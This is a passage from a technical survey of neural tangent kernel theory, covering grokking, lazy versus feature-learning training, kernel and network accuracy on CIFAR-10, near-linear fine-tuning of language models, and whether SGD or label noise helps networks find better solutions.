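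Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a general limit from the same symmetry. For some constant C, any kernel method that treats all renamings alike and trains on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared loss at least half that of always predicting zero. To do better, it needs at least a fixed share of the whole table, however large p is. Two-layer networks with quadratic neurons can reach low classification error from about p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring logarithms, which is a share of the table that shrinks as p grows. This holds if the networks separate the correct answers from the others by a wide enough margin relative to their largest weight.

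The lower bound applies to squared loss, and a classifier can have a high squared loss but still rank the correct answer first every time. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a similar bound on accuracy as an open problem. In practice, test accuracy was near random in at least one network, the one in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

Mohamadi and colleagues also measured how much the tangent kernel changed in two-layer networks and a one-layer Transformer. The kernel barely changed until the networks had fitted their training data, and then it changed substantially. Smaller starting weights, which take a network out of the linearised regime sooner, shortened or removed the delay between fitting and generalising, but slowed training.

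### How networks leave the kernel solution

If a network were exactly linear in its parameters and had no weight decay, training with squared loss would stop at the kernel's interpolant and grokking would never happen. Lyu and colleagues show how weight decay can end the linearised regime in a real network. They start from weights α times as large as some fixed starting point, with α large and an initial output of zero. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights roughly as

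θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ(0)/α = e^(−λt) θ(0)

while their direction hardly changes. Large weights keep the network lazy, so it first behaves like the kernel solution. The weights lose the extra factor α at about

t = (ln α)/λ

and Lyu and colleagues prove that the change of regime is sharp around this time when α is very large. Soon afterwards, the network satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. These conditions do not guarantee that the weights really are the smallest. The proof covers smooth networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power, which excludes the ReLU.

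Their experiment on a 97-by-97 multiplication table illustrates the two solutions. The network trains on 5% of the entries, about 470 numbers, and has to predict the rest. It represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices that start as multiples of the identity. At this starting point, each entry shares parameters only with its mirror image. Training on one entry therefore changes only that entry and its mirror image, and the kernel solution fills every other unseen entry with zero. A multiplication table has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row, and the small-weight solution can exploit this.

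Gradient descent fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts the change at about 230,000 steps. This is the right order of magnitude, given that the theorem assumes a very large α.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, obtained grokking without weight decay or any other penalty, using plain gradient descent on a two-layer network whose weights grew during training. The target was the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. Kernel regression needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while networks that learn features can learn it from a number proportional to D. With a sample size between these two, the network first approached the kernel solution and then aligned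 its weights with the relevant direction.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant made training lazier and the delay longer, and a small one removed the delay. In the limit of an infinite constant, the network kept the kernel's poor solution. The same constant also controlled grokking on MNIST digits and in a one-layer Transformer trained on modular addition, although neither experiment isolates the effect as cleanly as the small model does.

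Grokking matches the hypothesis more closely than any other behaviour described so far. In grokking, a deterministic training method first reaches a solution that fits the training data but predicts new data badly, and feature learning later finds a better one. However, the early solution is not a suboptimal minimum of the data-fitting loss, and the networks studied by Lyu et al. and Kumar et al. leave it without any randomness in the training steps.

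### Can a linearised network learn features?

Researchers disagree about whether the mathematics of the linearised regime rules out feature learning. In the theory, each neuron's activation changes by a vanishing amount as the width grows. The best counterargument is that a feature need not be a single neuron. Interpretability researchers often look for features in weighted combinations of many activations, and some combinations, including the network's output, do change. Kernels have also matched ordinary networks on several tasks, which would be surprising if everything important depended on changes in the hidden layers.

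Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons in its last hidden layer. If each activation changes by about 0.01, the changes can add up to about 1 along the direction of the output weights, but only about 0.01 along a randomly chosen direction. Both changes are small compared with the whole vector of activations, so a method that looks for the directions in which activations vary most would mainly find the random features present before training.

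The stronger argument that networks don't learn features in the linearised regime concerns transfer, or using what a network learned on one task to learn another from fewer examples. Training on the first task leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, so only the learned function carries over, as the starting point for the second task. The network then has to learn the difference between the new target and the old function, as follows from the closed-form solution given earlier.

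This helps if the two targets are nearly the same. If the new target is the exact negative of the old one, the network has to learn a function twice as large, and its squared test error is four times what it would have been starting from the zero function. For unrelated targets of the same size, the error doubles on average. If two image tasks both required recognising wheels, the network would gain nothing from the overlap unless wheels affected both outputs in a similar way.

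Some combinations of activations can therefore change in the linearised regime, but training does not produce features that make a range of new tasks easier. This is exactly true only at infinite width. In a finite network the kernel changes slightly, which could carry some useful information from one task to the next.

### When feature learning makes predictions worse

Leaving the linearised regime does not always help. Lyu and colleagues showed that it can help or fail to help with the same kind of model, a linear classifier whose weight on each coordinate is uₖ² − vₖ². Training in the kernel phase favours the classifier with the widest margin in ordinary distance, which tends to use many coordinates, while later training favours a classifier that relies on only a few.

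In the first experiment, three of 100,000 coordinates determined the label, and there were 256 training examples. Standard bounds suggest that the kernel solution needs on the order of 300,000 examples (the number of relevant coordinates times the dimension), while the later solution needs only about 100. As expected, the network fitted the training set quickly and reached 100% test accuracy much later.

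In the second experiment, a wide gap separated the two classes along a random direction, which generally involves all the coordinates. With 32 training examples, the kernel solution reached 100% test accuracy. After much longer training, test accuracy suddenly dropped to nearly 50%, the same as guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". In this case, the network overfits because it leaves the linearised regime.

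Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, found a similar disadvantage for smooth targets. They compared two exact fits to noiseless data on a sphere in d dimensions. One was the NTK interpolant. The other, which represents feature learning, was the two-layer ReLU network with the smallest total output weight when each neuron's input weights have length one. This network uses no more neurons than there are training examples. Gradient descent from small starting weights produced similarly sparse networks even without a penalty.

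If the test error falls as n^(−β), their calculations for a very smooth target give

β = 2d/(d − 1) for the NTK

β = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for feature learning

In five dimensions, these exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data would divide the NTK's error by about 316 and the feature-learning network's error by about 56. The NTK's error falls faster because the NTK adds up smooth kernel functions, while the feature-learning network adds up a limited number of ReLU neurons, each with a sharp kink. When the target is rough enough, the kinks matter less and both errors fall at the same rate. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but Petrini and colleagues checked its predictions with simulations in several dimensions.

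They suggest that the same mechanism explains why feature learning reduces the accuracy of fully connected networks on some image benchmarks. Slightly stretching or bending an image rarely changes its correct class, so a good classifier should vary smoothly under such deformations. In their measurements, classifiers from lazy training varied less under these deformations than those from networks that had learned features.

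## Measured performance of linearised and ordinary networks

On some constructed problems, a fixed kernel needs far more data than a network that learns features. How much this matters in practice depends on how much accuracy linearised networks lose on real data and whether the networks people use train in the linearised regime.

### An infinitely wide network on CIFAR-10

Kernel regression gives the predictions of an infinitely wide network without training one. In *On Exact Computation*, Arora and colleagues used this to test convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They derived a layer-by-layer formula for the convolutional NTK and ran it on all of CIFAR-10. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of pixels. For 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten convolutional layers,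 it is on the order of 10¹⁶.

They compared each kernel with a finite network of the same architecture. For a fair comparison, they trained the finite networks without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Half of the architectures used global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracies.

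| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, about ten points above any earlier fixed kernel and 5.5 points below the matching network. The kernel did better than the network in four of the ten comparisons, all with six layers or fewer. Depth helped the networks much more than the kernels. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points and slightly lowered the kernel's.

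At 11 layers, pooling added 11.5 points to the kernel's accuracy and 13.4 to the network's. Both gains are larger than the difference in accuracy between the kernel and the network, so a fixed kernel keeps much of the benefit of a good architecture.

The kernel predictor fits every training label exactly, so the gap does not come from training getting stuck at a suboptimal minimum. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits, but feature learning is a more likely explanation for the gap than finite width itself, because networks with μP scaling learn features even at infinite width.

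The scores themselves are now history. Even in 2019, the ResNet18 of Liu and colleagues did far better with the usual additions to training.

### Small and large datasets

The kernel's disadvantage depends on the amount of data. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) cites a later comparison by Arora and co-workers in which NTKs performed well on datasets of a few hundred examples. With so few examples, a network has little information about which features are useful, so it may gain little from changing them.

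Arora and colleagues also tested their kernels with only 2,000 training images. The test error of the 11-layer kernel with pooling fell from 48.1% with 2,000 images to 22.6% with 50,000, or roughly as n^(−0.23), where n is the number of training images. At that rate, the kernel would need about 160,000 images to match the 17.1% error that the network reached with 50,000. Two measurements are a weak basis for extrapolation, but they show how a gap of a few percentage points in error can correspond to a threefold difference in data.

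Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran studied this question in *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*. A scaling law is a regular relationship between test error and the amount of data or network size. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) cite this work in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* as evidence that the NTK predicts the scaling laws of finite networks poorly. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite it alongside the work of Ghorbani and colleagues in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and conclude that linearised models often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

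### Fixed features or overfitting?

A kernel can lose to a network because its features suit the task badly, or because fitting every label exactly lets noise into its predictions. One way to separate the two losses is to give the same kernel the best possible ridge penalty or stopping time, and to write the gap as

E_exact − E_network = (E_exact − E_tuned) + (E_tuned − E_network)

where E_exact is the test error of the kernel's exact fit, E_tuned is its error with the best penalty, and E_network is the network's error. The difference E_exact − E_tuned measures the harm from fitting exactly. The difference E_tuned − E_network measures the cost of the fixed features, although it understates this cost if the network itself overfits.

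In the earlier example with four training points, most of the kernel's test error came from fitting those points exactly. The CIFAR-10 table has no equivalent of E_tuned, so it shows how much accuracy the infinitely wide network lost, but not how much of that drop came from overfitting.

Another approach is to change only the kernel. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a network normally until time t, replaced it with its first-order expansion around the weights it had reached, and then trained only this linear model. With t = 0, the network is linearised from the start. With t at three or four epochs (passes through the training data), the final test error was about a third of that at t = 0.

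Both versions end with linear training on the same images and labels, so linear training alone is not the problem. The kernel at initialisation is worse than the kernel after a few epochs. However, the later linear model also starts from a partly trained function, which accounts for some of its accuracy. A cleaner test would fit the labels using only the later kernel, starting from the zero function.

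Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained networks on small problems and then used each network's final tangent kernel for kernel regression. The regression had nearly the same test error as the network itself at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000 neurons, for both lazy and feature-learning networks. On these problems, the advantage of feature learning therefore lies in the kernel that training produces. The starting kernel had higher error. The labels contained no noise, so fitting wrong labels did not cause this.

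These networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, so their better kernels did not depend on random training steps either.

### Variation between finite networks

Atanasov and colleagues identified a third source of error, which appears only at finite width. The kernel of a finite network depends slightly on its random starting weights, so each initialisation leads to a slightly different interpolant. In the earlier network with two inputs 60 degrees apart, the off-diagonal kernel entry is 1/6 at infinite width. With 1,000 neurons, it typically varies by about 0.007 between initialisations.

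This differs from the random initial function, which remains after training even at infinite width. Atanasov and colleagues removed that function by subtracting the network's initial output.

Their target functions were polynomials of the input's component along one direction. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 training sets with each of 20 random initialisations. Averaging the predictions of the 20 networks that shared a training set showed how much of the error came from the initialisation.

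Lazy networks always had a higher test error than the infinitely wide kernel, but averaging brought their error close to the kernel's. Arora and colleagues found a similar result in their 2019 experiments on CIFAR images. Linearising networks of practical size could lower accuracy by five points even on the simple task of telling aeroplanes from cars, so the team computed the exact kernel instead.

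The variation matters sooner than one might expect. For these targets, the squared error of the infinitely wide kernel falls as 1/n², while the error due to random starts is of order 1/m for a network of width m. The two are equal when

n ≈ √m

ignoring constants. Making the network 100 times wider thus increases this number of examples only tenfold. If the kernel's error falls more slowly, as n^(−β), the crossover comes at about m^(1/β), which is m² for β = 1/2. Atanasov and colleagues expect slower decay, and so a later crossover, on realistic tasks.

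Networks that learned features outperformed the infinitely wide kernel over a middle range of dataset sizes. With enough data, they too did worse than the kernel, because their random variation remained while the kernel's error kept falling. Feature learning reduced this variation and increased the amount of data needed before the networks fell behind. On CIFAR images, wide residual networks that learned features outperformed lazy ones, and the lazy ones gained more from averaging.

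A linearised finite network can therefore predict badly for a reason that is neither a poor minimum nor label noise.

### How the kernel moves in ordinary training

Fort and colleagues also showed how far ordinary image networks are from the linearised regime. They mainly studied ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found similar results for a wide residual network and a simple convolutional network.

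The measure of kernel change compared kernel matrices from different times in training and ignored their overall scale, so growth alone did not count as change. The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed. The patterns of active and inactive ReLU neurons changed in the same way.

Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which would slow the kernel's movement anyway. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and saw the same slowdown.

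The kernel continued to improve after the first few epochs. Linearised training matched the accuracy of full training only if it began after 15% to 45% of the total training time, when most of the useful change in the kernel had taken place.

This does not necessarily conflict with the close match that Lee and colleagues found for a wide residual network, because whether a network trains in the kernel regime depends on the training settings as well as the architecture. Fort and colleagues used settings that gave good accuracy, and with those settings the kernel changed a lot.

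### How wide a network has to be

Wenger and colleagues asked whether networks at practical widths meet the conditions the theory relies on. Their experiments extend earlier empirical work, including *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues (2020).

One experiment tested two conditions under which natural gradient descent, a method that takes the curvature of the problem into account, provably converges fast. As before, J is the matrix of output gradients on the training inputs, s is its smallest singular value at the start and f₀(X) lists the starting outputs. The first condition is that s is positive, so that the network can fit any labels. The other is that J stays nearly constant:

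‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ s/6 whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 3‖y − f₀(X)‖/s

Wenger and colleagues first used a two-layer ReLU network with only 16 training examples, a case the theory covers. The condition that s be positive was clearly met at a width m of about 500, but the other condition still failed at a width of ten million. The change in J shrank only as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons.

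Deeper networks did not meet the condition either. For a ten-layer wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding images increased the excess.

The experiment shows that the theory's guarantee rarely applies in practice, but it doesn't prove that these networks are far from linear during training or that the theory's predictions are wrong. The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it must hold at every point within a large distance of the start. The linear model's own solution is at most ‖y − f₀(X)‖/s from the start, a third of that distance. Lee and colleagues followed only the path that training took and found close agreement at far smaller widths.

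In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured how far the weights moved and how much accuracy the networks lost on earlier tasks. In the linearised regime, wider networks should forget less because their weights barely move. A two-layer network trained on rotated MNIST digits did forget less as its width increased, and its relative weight change approached zero.

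The weights of wide residual networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet still moved substantially, even at widths beyond those in common use. Wider networks forgot less when trained for only a few epochs per task, but mainly because they had learned less to begin with. This benefit of width disappeared with full training on each task.

The third experiment used a network to choose between actions with uncertain rewards. A formula from NTK theory set how much the network explored unfamiliar actions. The network explored so much that its results were often no better than choosing at random, and increasing its width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A well-chosen constant worked much better than the formula.

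The hypothesis's first claim, that wide networks train in the linearised regime, therefore describes ordinary image networks trained from scratch poorly, even though it holds in the appropriate limit.

### Fine-tuning language models

Training is more likely to be linear during fine-tuning, when a developer takes a language model trained on a large body of text and trains it briefly on a specific task. If the model can almost do the task already, its weights may not have to move far.

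Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts missing words, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. They turned most tasks into missing-word problems. To classify a film review, for example, the model might choose between "great" and "terrible" to complete a sentence added at the end.

The tangent kernel was computed at the pretrained weights, so it contains the features the model learned from text. The table compares regression with this kernel to fine-tuning by SGD, with 64 examples per class.

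| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. Malladi and colleagues also measured two properties of the fine-tuned model, because a good kernel result does not show that fine-tuning itself was linear. The model's first-order expansion had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the model's kernel had to stay within a set distance of the starting kernel. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests.

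These thresholds are generous, because a linear model could miss almost half of the improvement and still pass. Malladi and colleagues chose them by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

The wording of the task made a large difference. When a new output layer was used instead of a prompt, the kernel fell as much as 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been three points. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which may have given the model too little information about the task.

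A theorem in the same paper explains why the prompt matters. It assumes that a wider pretrained model makes smaller errors on the task before fine-tuning, and that these errors vanish at infinite width. Fine-tuning then needs to change the model only slightly, and the linear expansion approximates this small change well. Adding a new output layer violates the assumption because the model's initial answers then do not improve with width.

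On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the kernel matched the performance of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. Malladi and colleagues attribute the nonlinearity to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

Their results also bear on why a model with over 100 million parameters does not overfit when it trains on a few dozen examples. In the linearised regime, whether the model overfits depends on how well the pretrained kernel suits the task, not on the number of parameters.

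### Later evidence on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not become linear automatically. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encouraged it with the distance penalty described earlier, with strength λ and the pretrained weights as the starting point. Without the penalty, their bound on this distance grows in proportion to the training time t. With it, the bound contains the factor

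(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

which never exceeds 1/λ.

The table shows results for RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The tasks are CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2. The "gap" is the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear counterpart.

| Task | λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap | Accuracy |
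|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 hardly affected accuracy. It reduced the distance by 64% on CoLA and 87% on SST-2, but reduced the gap by only 24% and 18%. The method therefore brings fine-tuning somewhat closer to linear training, although weak penalties on SST-2 made the gap larger than it was with no penalty.

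*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured the error of the first-order expansion in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on SST-2 and a coin-flip task. The errors ranged from about 0.0007 to 0.018. The two largest models had the smallest errors, but the models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested single updates to one layer of a language model. The linear prediction was accurate for step sizes up to 0.01 and failed at 0.1. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and their combined effect could leave the linear range even if each step stays within it.

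In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel's size changed during fine-tuning but its direction hardly did, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable.

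A change in size alone would be harmless. If the kernel matrix at time t is c(t)H, where H is its starting value, the training equation becomes

du/dt = −c(t) H(u − y)

The factor c(t) changes the speed of training but not the solution it reaches. However, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the kernel can still change in other directions by 14% of its size. The largest eigenvalues dominate this measure, so it could miss big relative changes in the directions with small eigenvalues, where the model learns finer details.

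The type of fine-tuning also affects how much the kernel changes. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from automatic scores of its own answers, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from given answers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, the kernel on 256 samples barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed much more under supervised fine-tuning.

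Near-linear training therefore approximates some fine-tuning reasonably well, especially when the model can almost do the task beforehand. But this gives little support to the hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns networks that start from random weights, while the fixed kernel in these cases comes from pretraining, when the model learned its features.

### How theorists now see the regime

Simon and colleagues (2026) treat linearised networks as a solvable special case, comparable to the harmonic oscillator in physics. Several of them, including Jacot, Bordelon, Atanasov and Karkada, developed the theory of the linearised regime. The theory shows how a network's architecture affects what it learns easily, and it can accurately predict test error for networks that are actually in the regime.

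They also consider linearised networks unrealistic in important ways. These networks don't learn features, and their training avoids the difficulties of a loss surface with many valleys. Simon and colleagues suggest studying infinite-width limits in which the hidden layers change, rather than the NTK limit. No general theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters.

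They write that recent evidence, including work by Malladi and colleagues, suggests a near-linear regime for fine-tuning language models. This claim is somewhat stronger than Malladi and colleagues' results support, since six of their 14 tasks did not consistently pass the tests.

The paper prompted a sceptical review on LessWrong. The reviewer partly retracted it a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer still rejects the NTK as an account of how real networks learn, but gives more credit to the mean-field limit and the work that led to μP, because they allow feature learning and have made predictions that experiments confirmed.

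The writer mistakenly objects that only the last layer's weights change noticeably in the NTK limit. Both the measurements of Lee and colleagues and the kernel formula of Jacot and colleagues contradict this. The writer's objection about missing features does not depend on this point. The writer also says that no theory yet explains why SGD finds solutions that generalise in networks with more parameters than they need.

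## Whether random noise in training finds better minima

Under the hypothesis, linearised networks find poor solutions partly because their training lacks random noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, mention nearly the same idea, that gradient descent necessarily overfits at suboptimal minima because it trains in the linearised regime. They attribute it to *Shape Matters*, but *Shape Matters* claims only that, in one model, noiseless gradient descent quickly reaches a global minimum that predicts badly.

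### SGD in an exactly linear model

In a linear model, SGD and full-batch gradient descent reach the same interpolant if both converge to zero loss, because every step is a linear combination of the rows of J, the model's gradients at initialization on the training inputs. The parameters therefore always have the form θ₀ + Jᵀα, with one number αᵢ for each training example, and only one point of this form fits every label.

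The earlier example with two inputs 60 degrees apart illustrates this. The labels are 1 and −1, and the outputs start at zero. The step size is 2, so each SGD step fits the chosen input's label exactly.

| Step | Example used | Output on x₁ | Output on x₂ | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | 0.56 | −1 | 2 | −2.67 |
| 3 | x₁ | 1 | −0.85 | 2.89 | −2.67 |
| 4 | x₂ | 0.95 | −1 | 2.89 | −2.96 |

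The coefficients approach 3 and −3, the same values that full-batch training reaches. If SGD draws the same example twice in a row, the second step does nothing, because the error on that example is already zero. The random draws affect the path and the number of steps, but not the final coefficients.

Minibatch noise also vanishes at an exact fit, as noted earlier, so SGD cannot leave a bad interpolant once it has reached one.

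SGD noise cannot help here by moving training into flatter minima, because all the minima of a linearised model with squared loss have the same curvature (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020, *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*).

SGD and full-batch training can still give different results if they stop early, and SGD with a constant step size keeps fluctuating if the labels conflict. But if a linearised network reaches an interpolant that predicts badly, replacing full-batch training with SGD does not improve the predictions.

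### When the network is only nearly linear

A real network is not exactly linear, so noise might push it out of the linearised regime. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, analysed this for a continuous-time approximation of SGD. The noise in their version depends on the current errors and vanishes at an exact fit, as minibatch noise does, whereas "Langevin dynamics" often means gradient descent with random noise of constant strength.

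They assume that the network's output starts at zero, that its tangent kernel starts out positive definite, and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the outputs, as squared loss is. They also limit the noise relative to the curvature of the loss, and show that sufficiently wide networks with smooth nonlinearities meet this condition. The expected training loss then falls exponentially towards its minimum while the parameters stay within a certain distance of their starting values. The probability that the parameters ever leave this neighbourhood is at most of order 1/α, where α is the factor that multiplies the network's output.

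In a small experiment, Oberweis and Cayci trained a tanh network with 600 neurons on 800 examples. With α = 1/8, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue kept falling slowly, but with α = 8 or more it seemed to settle above zero. The theory concerns training loss and gives no guarantee about test error, but it shows that training can be random and still remain in the linearised regime.

### Noise that does not fade

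Constant Gaussian noise behaves differently even in a linear model, because it also moves the parameters in directions that have no effect on the training outputs. In the earlier model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with the single training input (1, 2) and label 1, gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4). Moving the parameters along the direction (2, −1) does not change the training output, so gradient descent does not reverse the movement. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each parameter, they typically drift about 1 in this direction over 10,000 steps. The prediction at (1, 0) is then typically within about 0.9 of 0.2, and becomes less reliable the longer training continues. A penalty on large weights, such as the one Tsipory and colleagues use, would limit the drift.

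Label noise does not cause this drift. A random error in the label yᵢ changes the length of an SGD step and may reverse it, but the step still lies along row i of J. The parameters fluctuate around the interpolant that gradient descent finds, and they settle there if the learning rate shrinks suitably. So label noise does not lead an exactly linear model to a better solution either.

It can do so in a nonlinear model. The model in *Shape Matters* is

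f(x) = Σₖ vₖ² xₖ

where r of the d true values of vₖ are 1 and the rest are 0. The effect of label noise on vₖ is proportional to vₖ itself. A simple random walk shows why this matters. Suppose each step multiplies v by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average value of v stays constant, but one step up and one step down together multiply it by 0.75. After 50 steps of each kind, v is less than a millionth of its starting value. If each step instead added or subtracted 0.5, a step up and a step down would cancel.

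The proof uses this effect in three stages. A high learning rate first shrinks every vₖ to at most 1/d. A lower rate then lets the r useful coordinates grow, because fitting the data moves them towards 1, while the others continue to shrink. Lowering the rate again removes most of the remaining error. With probability at least 0.9, SGD recovers the true values from about r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

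The theorem requires very large label noise. If d is 100 and every vₖ starts at 1, the random errors in the labels must be at least 10,000 in size, up to constant and logarithmic factors, while the true labels are typically about √r in size.

The same paper proves that constant Gaussian noise has no such benefit in this model. If the true values are all zero and there are at most d/3 examples, the usual formula for the long-run distribution of the parameters integrates to infinity, so training never settles into a stable distribution. When VGG19, an image network, was trained on CIFAR-100 with large batches, adding Gaussian noise improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while label noise improved it by about 15 points, matching the accuracy of small-batch training.

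### How label noise ends the linearised regime

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* extends the analysis to the network f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · x), in which both layers train. The output weights aᵢ start much smaller than the first-layer weights. Let e be the error on the current example, including the random error in its label. One SGD step changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² by

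−η²e² ((wᵢ · x)² − aᵢ²‖x‖²)

Since aᵢ is small, this is usually negative, and the first-layer weights shrink a little at each step. The shrinking stops with clean labels, because e goes to zero, but continues with label noise of size σ, because e stays at around σ. Every neuron provably ends up moving further than the linearised regime allows, with probability approaching one as the width grows.

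Once all the weights are small, the network enters a second phase in which its neurons turn towards the true solution. The analysis of this phase uses plain gradient descent. The link between the phases is incomplete, because the proof that the weights become small covers only a simplified process in which the output weights switch at random between fixed values.

The conditions are also far from those used in practice. The published version requires a learning rate η of at most 1/C⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C, and at least 1/η² training examples for the second phase. Even C = 2 would mean a learning rate of about 10⁻²⁹ and more than 10⁵⁷ examples.

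In ordinary training settings, the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose by about 1.5 percentage points when the researchers randomly changed 5% to 20% of the labels at each step. They also trained wide residual networks on 64 CIFAR-10 images using full batches and the NTK scaling. These networks closely followed their linear approximations when the labels were clean, but with label noise they departed from the approximations and their first-layer weights shrank.

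Randomness may not be essential to this mechanism. The formula above contains e², so it does not depend on whether a label is too high or too low. Raising and lowering the labels in a fixed alternating order should therefore also shrink the weights, if the output weights stay small. The researchers found direct evidence with full-batch sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which calculates each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. This method is deterministic, and it also took the wide residual network out of the linearised regime.

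### Matching SGD with full batches

Geiping and colleagues tested whether ordinary image networks need minibatch noise. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, momentum, weight decay, and random crops and flips. They then switched to full batches and made several changes, one after another.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
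| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run made the same number of passes through the data as SGD but took only one step per pass. Longer training began with a slow increase in the learning rate. Gradient clipping limits the gradient's length, here to 0.25, which prevents very large steps without changing their direction.

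The penalty comes from earlier mathematical work on SGD with finite steps. To a good approximation, SGD behaves as if it were following the gradient of

L(θ) + (η/4) × (average of ‖∇L_b(θ)‖² over the batches b)

where L_b is the loss on one batch. The extra term favours parameters at which every batch has a small gradient, instead of only the dataset as a whole. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using blocks of images that never changed.

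About 18 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy separating full-batch training from SGD were recovered before the penalty was added. The original full-batch run had also fitted its training images poorly, so its low accuracy was mostly a failure to train well rather than overfitting. After clipping, the training loss was similar to SGD's. Adding simple random noise to the original full-batch run did not close the gap. One kind of noise raised accuracy to 79.25%, and another lowered it to 61.41%.

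The same full-batch method slightly outperformed SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, where the researchers also raised the clipping limit, it reached 93.9%, compared with 94.4% for SGD.

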